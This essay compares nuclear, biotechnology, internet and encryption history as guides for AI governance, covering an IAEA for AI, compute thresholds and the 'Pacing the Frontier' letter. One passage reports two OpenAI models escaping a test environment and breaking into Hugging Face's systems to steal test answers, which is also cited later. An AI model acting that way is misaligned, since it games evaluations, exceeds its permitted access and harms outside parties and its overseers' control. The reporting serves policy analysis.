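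Under the Goldberg Rule, an analyst starts with the story. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recalls that governments took until 1957, more than a decade after the Second World War, to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). President Eisenhower had proposed it in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology and prevent the spread of weapons. He also wanted to make nuclear technology look legitimate despite its risks and to shape the new world order. The IAEA therefore promoted nuclear energy as well as carrying out inspections, and access to the technology gave states a reason to join, but people who want an IAEA for AI often mention only the inspectors.

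In the table, "Analysts" marks a point that writers on AI governance make themselves, and "Added" marks an entry that the exercise prompts.

| List | Entry for December 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Companies lead the development of the most capable AI | Analysts |
| Known | Some of them hold unreleased models stronger than their public ones | Added |
| Known | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators | Added |
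| Unclear | Whether inspectors would check chips, training runs or finished models | Added |
| Unclear | How much compute a dangerous model needs | Added |
| Unclear | Whether the United States and China would let inspectors in | Added |
| Presumed | The IAEA has worked | Analysts |
| Presumed | Inspectors could tell permitted AI from forbidden AI | Analysts |
| Presumed | A new agency would be ready in time | Analysts |
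| Presumed | The industry would not capture the agency | Analysts |
| Likeness | The same technology has peaceful and dangerous uses | Analysts |
| Likeness | The founders could not foresee how the technology would develop | Analysts |
| Difference | Nuclear inspectors track physical material; AI is software | Analysts |
| Difference | States controlled the risky technology in the 1950s; companies do now | Analysts |
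| Difference | Hiroshima had shown the danger; AI has had no equivalent | Analysts |

The IAEA has done some of its jobs better than others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring compliance. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) lists failures. Inspectors relied partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to uncover Iraq's covert programme in 1991, North Korea left the NPT in 2003 with limited consequences, and veto-holding members of the UN Security Council can protect themselves and their allies. These accounts are compatible because the agency is fairly good at checking what governments declare but has little power over a government that hides its programme or withdraws from the treaty. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds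 that states, acting through groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, impose the export controls sometimes credited to the IAEA. An agency for AI would also need states to impose such controls.

The difference between physical material and software affects the lesson most directly. An inspector can weigh uranium and compare the result with the accounts, but someone can copy a trained model in an afternoon without removing the original. Röhrlich argues that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay, in reply to critics who sometimes say that nuclear technology has a hard line and AI has none. She adds that states settled on the instruments they could agree to rather than the most foolproof ones. Negotiators could draw lines for AI too, but checking compliance would still require something to inspect.

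The role of companies is a smaller obstacle than it looks. The IAEA already inspects privately owned power stations under agreements with governments, and governments could agree to similar inspections of AI companies. The companies' political influence is a more serious worry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Gordon Goldstein, who wrote *Lessons in Disaster*, describes Anthropic urging arms control on its rivals in June 2026. Companies that help design an inspectorate may design one that suits them, a risk of capture that *The Open-Weight Paradox* raises.

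Critics also argue that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in a way they do not about AI. Röhrlich thinks it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Baruch Plan failed within a few years of the bombing. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep weapons from spreading further. On that account, a treaty on AI depends more on a shared interest in restraint than on shared fear. The main states seem to accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, which is some evidence of common concern, but a state can accept this and still conclude that it should build the technology first.

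If an AI agency took as long to set up as the IAEA, one that governments began to plan in 2023 would open in the mid-2030s. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes starting with a modest body and letting its safeguards grow, as the IAEA's did. This is the strongest part of the comparison. The IAEA's history supports starting a limited inspectorate before governments agree on everything, provided that they can specify something for it to inspect. It gives much less reason to expect the inspectorate to stop a determined state.

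Alexander's question is what would change people's minds. Supporters could say they would give up on inspecting data centres, and put the money into testing finished models, if a trial team with full access to a willing company failed to find a training run that staff had hidden. Opponents could say they would support a small agency if the United States and China each let foreign inspectors count the chips at one site for a year. Both groups should also say what they would do if someone trained a dangerous model on too few chips for inspectors to notice, because this now looks more likely than when most of these proposals appeared.

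### Chips and uranium

Proposals for AI inspections usually focus on computing hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT and the IAEA among the clearest precedents for advanced AI. Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024) make the main argument for governing compute. As Hatz summarizes it, chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, which gives governments leverage that they lack over data and algorithms. Mauricio Baker (2023) studied how states verified nuclear arms control. He is cautiously hopeful that verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, if inspectors concentrate on things like chips and governments develop the methods and institutions early.

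Sastry and colleagues admit two limits to the analogy. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden chips would be harder for inspectors to detect than nuclear material. Once someone releases the weights of a trained model (the numbers that make it work), other people can run it without repeating the training, and nuclear technology has no real parallel to this. Sastry and colleagues therefore borrow the idea of controlling a scarce input without claiming that chips behave like uranium.

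*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), an article on which measurements AI companies could use to slow down safely, showed a further difference. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He wrote that recent gains in capability have come mainly from algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心, he also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that number to decide which models count as frontier models.

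The IAEA estimates that a bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and physics keeps that figure from falling very far, but the compute needed for a given level of AI falls whenever researchers find a better method. By a rough calculation, 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, if each ran at 40 per cent of its peak speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 10²⁵, the lower threshold that Anthropic has recommended since June 2026, about 2,900 chips could do the work in the same time, and a site of that size would be much easier to hide from inspectors.

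In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let everyone share new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that if Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, an equivalent model would still take 10²⁶. His answer is fair for 2026, but another threefold improvement would lower the figure to about 3 × 10²⁵.

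Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use it for experiments as well as for the final training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips available for research. In this model, if a government halved those chips and labour stayed the same, progress would fall by about 27 per cent. This favours rules on the total computing power a developer has for research over rules on the size of one training run. Such rules would slow the discovery of new methods but would not stop a small group from using a method others had already published. Inspecting chips still looks more practical than inspecting software, but it probably gains less time than controls on uranium did,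 and governments would have to keep lowering the threshold.

### Uses without a close likeness

Hatz's central argument is that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear technology often overlook uses of the analogy other than copying policy. Researchers draw on nuclear history to borrow concepts, learn what will not work and widen the range of options that people take seriously. She argues that these uses require some similarity between the two technologies, but less than copying a policy would.

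She is right about borrowed concepts as long as the borrower states the assumptions afresh. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues (2022) combined the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with features of a patent race. Their model implies that investment in safety can increase risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Readers can check that reasoning without deciding whether AI resembles the bomb. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, however, includes a prediction that vulnerable states will hold back. That prediction draws some of its credibility from the Cold War, so its users need to ask whether the conditions that made deterrence work then exist now.

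The two lists matter most for warnings. "The Baruch Plan failed, so an unequal AI treaty will fail" has the same form as Lodge's remark about Munich, and its pessimism does not make it safer. Hatz says that in warnings, insight comes from the differences, and her example is the criticism of an IAEA for AI. But those critics found the insight by comparing the two cases item by item, as Neustadt and May recommend, so her point is a good reason to write the Differences list carefully.

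An analogy needs the lists of likenesses and differences least when people use it to widen the options. In 1946 the United States formally proposed international control of the most powerful technology it had, which is enough to show that a government can make such an offer. Hatz says that the precedent legitimises discussion of equally ambitious plans for AI. Schlesinger's suspicion that people use analogies for justification applies here too. Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), who revive the idea of international control for AI, acknowledge that it has no modern precedent and would require states to give up a good deal of sovereignty. Anyone who argues that states would do so is making a forecast, and should compare 1946 with the present before relying on it.

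## Testing the biotechnology and internet analogies

In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as precedents for AI. He chose these four because influential people already wanted to borrow from them and because they differ considerably. For each technology, he summarises how people came to govern it and how it resembles and differs from AI. He also asks whether it poses safety or security risks, has military as well as civilian uses, is hard for newcomers to develop, and depends on physical things that someone could control. He answers yes to all four questions for nuclear technology, but only to the first two for encryption.

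He identifies three themes. Governance works only as long as developers and governments agree on norms for developing and using the technology. Physical assets are much easier to control than software or knowledge. Public and private bodies have to work together, whatever form the partnership takes.

Vermeer infers that the best precedent depends on how AI develops. If it is dangerous, expensive and reliant on hardware that inspectors can monitor, an agency like the IAEA might suit it. If it poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, he warns against copying encryption controls and prefers the approach of geneticists, who agreed on safety rules with the help of trusted scientific bodies.

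Some of Vermeer's judgements are now out of date. He wrote that public bodies did not yet lead AI governance in the United States. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing the most advanced models. Vermeer also thought that accounts of AI catastrophe, unlike those of nuclear war, were not detailed enough to base policy on. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. The incident was not a catastrophe, but it gives policymakers a concrete case of a developer losing control of its models.

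His forecast about moratoria has held up better. He expected them to fail unless researchers agreed about the risks, but added that an alarming incident might change that. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. A week after the disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so.

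### What happened at Asilomar, and afterwards

In the short version of the Asilomar story, biologists saw a danger in their own research, paused it, met in California in February 1975, wrote safety rules, and then resumed work. The story is a popular precedent for letting AI developers govern themselves. In *The Asilomar Conference*, written for MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, Grace (2015) examined what the episode could teach people preparing for advanced AI.

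Under the Goldberg Rule, the story goes back to 1972. Paul Berg's group at Stanford had joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Berg dropped the next step, putting the result into living bacteria, after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier way of making such recombinant DNA, and scientists at the conference where he spoke voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. David Baltimore of MIT recalled, in slides published by the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2022), that the Academy was slow to respond. Berg called a few colleagues and formed a committee himself, which the Academy later made official.

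In July 1974 the committee published a letter calling for a voluntary halt to certain experiments, and researchers everywhere complied. About 140 people, nearly all of them life scientists, attended the Asilomar conference the following February. The organisers kept the genetic engineering of humans and biological weapons off the agenda. Even so, James Watson, who had signed the letter, voted against the final document, as did Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen. The majority recommended containment rules matched to the risk of each experiment. Grace treats these recommendations as the end of the moratorium, whereas *We've Been Here Before*, by the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser, describes them as a temporary extension of it.

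The scientists faced outside pressure even at the conference. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports that one of the few non-scientists there had the job of warning them how severely society would react if a dangerous organism escaped. Grace lists legal liability and the prospect of legislation among the factors that seemed to matter.

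In June 1976 the federal government issued guidelines based largely on the Asilomar recommendations, and scientists who wanted NIH money had to follow them. On the evening they were issued, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on experiments that Harvard and MIT wanted to conduct there. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how a review board then held public meetings twice a week throughout the autumn. The experiments faced a complete ban if the board could not propose rules that the city council would accept. In February 1977 the council unanimously passed an ordinance that went further than the federal guidelines, adding a local biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Several other American cities held similar debates.

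The longer history supports a different lesson. While the scientists' restraint provided time and a draft, a funding body and local governments turned that draft into binding rules. Aidinoff and Kaiser also credit public participation with the trust that helped Cambridge become a centre of the biotechnology industry, but this is harder to establish because Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT. It is safer to conclude that strict local rules did not prevent the industry from growing.

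It is also uncertain whether Asilomar's precautions averted any harm. Scientists later learned that DNA often moves between organisms in nature, so the new combinations were less unusual than they had seemed, and regulators relaxed the guidelines over the years. The conference is still good evidence that scientists can agree on precautions quickly.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories to an open letter on 28 July, the day it appeared. They included Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "pace" AI development, especially once AI systems begin to design their successors. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company in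 a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The table compares the letter with the biologists' actions in 1973–77. It uses the same labels as the IAEA table. The "Analysts" entries are points Vermeer makes about genetic engineering and AI in general.

| List | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | The people developing the technology raised the alarm | Analysts |
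| Likeness | They asked a national body for help | Analysts |
| Likeness | They expected large benefits from continuing | Analysts |
| Difference | Biologists worked with physical organisms; AI is software | Analysts |
| Difference | Biologists stopped some experiments first; the letter asks nobody to stop | Added |
| Difference | Biologists feared a possible accident; OpenAI had just had a real one | Added |
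| Difference | The NIH paid for much of the research; AI companies can pay for their own | Added |
| Difference | A company that pauses may lose its place to a rival or another country | Added |

Vermeer adds that AI has military uses and recombinant DNA did not. Grace's account makes this doubtful, since some people at the time worried about weapons and the organisers chose not to discuss the subject.

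Grace also judged in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk, whereas eminent biologists had led Asilomar. The signatures have largely removed that difference. They do not prove a consensus, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign.

The differences in funding and competition matter most. The NIH could refuse to fund a scientist who ignored its guidelines, but no agency has that leverage over a company with its own revenue. Nolan reports that experts think no single company can credibly slow down alone, so companies want a neutral system that could verify a slowdown and bind them all at once.

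Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* uses "Asilomar" for a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their research until a meeting can sort out the issues. "Pacing the Frontier" proposes neither a moratorium nor a meeting. The 1973 letter to the National Academy is a closer match, because in it scientists also asked an official body to take up a problem they could not settle themselves. If so, the useful precedent is that the Academy responded slowly and the scientists went ahead without waiting for it. Even so, federal guidelines took about three years.

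Politicians have so far played a different part in AI than they did in biotechnology. Cambridge's council threatened a ban to make scientists negotiate. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on pacing development, but they could only appeal for that coordination.

### Did light regulation make the internet flourish?

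Vermeer calls the early internet a possible "best-case scenario" for a partnership led by the private sector, and recommends delegating governance in the same way where AI poses minimal risks. Others want openness for AI more generally. Vermeer cites a 2023 statement published by Mozilla that favours "openness, transparency, and broad access" but does not mention the internet. Willison (2026) quotes a recent open letter on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The letter appeals to the history of open-source software.

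The strongest argument for light regulation goes beyond these statements. In 1974, when two engineers published the basic rules for connecting networks, nobody could have listed the internet's valuable uses. If officials had needed to approve each use, they would have approved only the ones they understood. Because they left the design to engineers, thousands of people could experiment at little expense, and the useful results spread. AI is also a general-purpose information technology that companies develop mainly for civilian customers, so on this argument governments should allow experimentation and act against particular harms when they appear.

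Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* offers a version of the last step, arguing that governments should regulate a technology's effects and leave the technology itself alone. Its example is that America regulated railway rates and worker safety but not the tracks and switches. The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because in 1893 Congress protected railway workers by requiring air brakes and automatic couplers, which are parts of the technology. The essay also assumes that thinking machines are not on the horizon, which is much less plausible now than when it was published.

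Much of the internet's early history is well documented. The Defense Department paid for the first research, and the government was an important early customer. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran the main network linking American researchers and encouraged private companies to build long-distance networks. In 1995 the NSF handed its infrastructure over to those companies. Engineers set technical standards through open discussion, and their standards body once refused a government request to make lawful surveillance easier.

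The claim that a lack of regulation caused the internet's growth is a presumption. The same history fits the view that public money caused it, by supporting the technology for two decades before there was much of a market, or that open standards mattered most, whoever set them. "Light regulation" is a judgment about this record, much as "indolence" was a judgment about Munich. Officials interfered little with the design but were heavily involved in the funding. An official who learned from the whole record might decide to fund public AI research rather than leave AI alone.

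Vermeer also notes that the internet's designers worried about privacy and security, but nobody at the start saw serious risks to human safety, whereas people have discussed such risks from AI since its beginnings. He observes that designers can change a technology most easily while its dangers are still hard to see. If they wait for harms to appear, changing it will be more difficult. He suggests, for instance, that a different design for the internet's address system might have made censorship harder for authoritarian governments.

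### Encryption as the contrasting case

The American government did try to keep control of encryption, which had almost no commercial use before the 1970s. Academics with NSF funding then invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop the funding and warned a professional society that a symposium would break arms-export rules. After bad publicity and congressional hearings, the NSA began talking with academics in 1979, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of research.

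Over the next two decades the government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, while banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on it. The agreement broke down. In 1996 a National Academies report found that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages, and within a few years the government removed most of the controls. Vermeer thinks the controls very likely slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users obtained it anyway. American companies lost sales abroad, and the weakened versions made for export left security flaws that were still being found in 2023.

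In the same decades, the same government left the internet alone and restricted encryption, and the internet did better. This resembles an experiment, but the difference in results may come from risk as well as policy. Officials restricted encryption because it threatened their intelligence-gathering, and they left the internet alone partly because it seemed harmless. The choice of date also matters, as it did when McGeorge Bundy compared Vietnam with the French war. An account of encryption that ends in the early 1980s would show a negotiated compromise that worked.

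In June 2026 the government tried export controls again. Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States, and that the company disabled them for everyone. The department relaxed the controls about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). Vermeer had advised policymakers to be wary of controls on software and model weights. That warning still applies to weights that anyone can download, but it is too broad for a model that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off. His warning against pitting national security against economic interests seems to hold up better, because the order also cut off Anthropic's American customers.

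### Three descriptions of the same problem

The table reconstructs what each comparison would supply for Khong's six tasks.

| Task | Recombinant DNA | The internet | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the situation | Researchers have found a hazard in their own work | An industry is finding uses nobody could foresee | A government wants to restrict software that people need |
| Assessing the stakes | Public health and the future of the field | Innovation and growth | Security, trade and trust in government |
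| Prescribing | Pause, agree on safety rules, resume | Fund research and leave the design to developers | Avoid broad controls and negotiate with industry |
| Predicting success | Good, if funders enforce the rules | Good, since the internet flourished | Poor for controls on copying |
| Judging moral rightness | People exposed to a risk should have a say in it | People should be free to build without permission | People are entitled to privacy and free speech |
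| Warning of dangers | An accident, then a public backlash | Early rules block good ideas | Controls weaken security at home |

OpenAI's breach shows how much depends on the first row, because people who accept the same facts can draw different lessons from it. Someone thinking of recombinant DNA would see an escape from a laboratory and want better containment before more experiments. Someone thinking of the internet could call it a familiar kind of security failure and point out that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. Someone thinking of encryption would naturally want to give more organisations strong defensive tools, and would distrust any official who wanted to restrict them.

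### Using several analogies at once

Aidinoff and Kaiser complain that commentators usually rely on a single episode, either the Manhattan Project or Asilomar. They recommend comparing several and noting where each fails to fit. Their own third case is forensic technology. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, the essay version in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how a judge rejected lie-detector evidence in a 1922 murder trial, yet by 1983 employers were using the device for more than a million tests a year. Lie detectors did harm because they were unreliable, whereas atomic bombs are dangerous because they work. The third case therefore corrects the other two, since an official who knew only about the Manhattan Project and Asilomar might never ask whether an AI system works well enough for its job.

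More analogies do not always help. Vermeer compares four technologies, and Aidinoff and Kaiser compare three, but they still disagree about Asilomar. Vermeer credits the scientific community with designing the guidelines, with help from trusted bodies, while Aidinoff and Kaiser call self-policing a small part of a larger process. They differ mainly because Vermeer's account of recombinant DNA ends with the federal guidelines, while Aidinoff and Kaiser's continues to the vote in Cambridge. The longer issue history corrected the analogy, which Vermeer's comparison with three other technologies had not done.

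Matthijs Maas's 2023 Institute for Law & AI review, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, examines how metaphors affect technology and policy at five stages. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) reports that the review sorts 55 analogies for AI into five categories. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, Maas argues that terms such as "critical strategic asset" and "agent" are neither strictly right nor wrong, and that policymakers should choose among them carefully because the choice could shape policy. A list like his helps people notice that they are using a metaphor, but it can equally help an advocate find a better one for a conclusion already reached.

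RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present decisions, tried using several histories in a one-day planning workshop in June 2024. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) describes the workshop and cites Neustadt and May on how history can widen the imagination. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. They practised backcasting, in which people imagine a desirable future and work out how society could have reached it. One group worked back from a 2045 in which AI helped run local democracy, and the other from a 2045 in which AI-enhanced and ordinary people lived in harmony.

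In the morning, each group worked on its scenario, mostly criticising it and sketching familiar routes to it. Over lunch, historians presented cases on machines that displaced workers, on investment booms and crashes, and on the monopolies of the late nineteenth century. When the groups revised their work in the afternoon, they discussed how institutions might change, how governments could regulate more flexibly, and whether AI services might become essential utilities.

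Lempert and colleagues think the histories helped broaden the discussion, but they did not formally evaluate this. The groups might have moved on in the afternoon anyway because they had finished their criticisms. Participants had also received 30 pages on the historical cases beforehand, so the histories could have influenced the morning discussion too. Most participants already had some connection with RAND or the institute. The organisers suggest surveying people before and after future workshops, and comparing groups with and without the histories.

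Two of their observations suggest that people picked the history that suited them. Participants from different professions favored different lessons, and when some said regulation had killed innovation in the railways, others blamed the unions. The proceedings record no attempt to settle the point, although both claims would have counted as presumed in Neustadt and May's lists.

Vermeer's scheme does not remove this freedom. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe will choose the internet, and someone who thinks it is dangerous will choose another case. Neither can learn from the histories how dangerous AI is. People can check analogies against one another better when they ask the same narrow question about each, such as whether voluntary restraint lasts once a lot of money is at stake. The 1974 moratorium held, but only for months and before the industry existed. The 1979 agreement on encryption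 broke down as commercial demand grew. Scientists called for a moratorium on editing human embryos in 2015, and three years later a researcher in China announced the birth of edited babies, although colleagues had known of his plans. Internet engineers, however, have followed voluntary standards for decades in a very profitable industry, because a network that ignores the standards cannot connect to the rest. A company that slows its AI research gets no such reward, so someone will probably need to enforce the promises made in July 2026.
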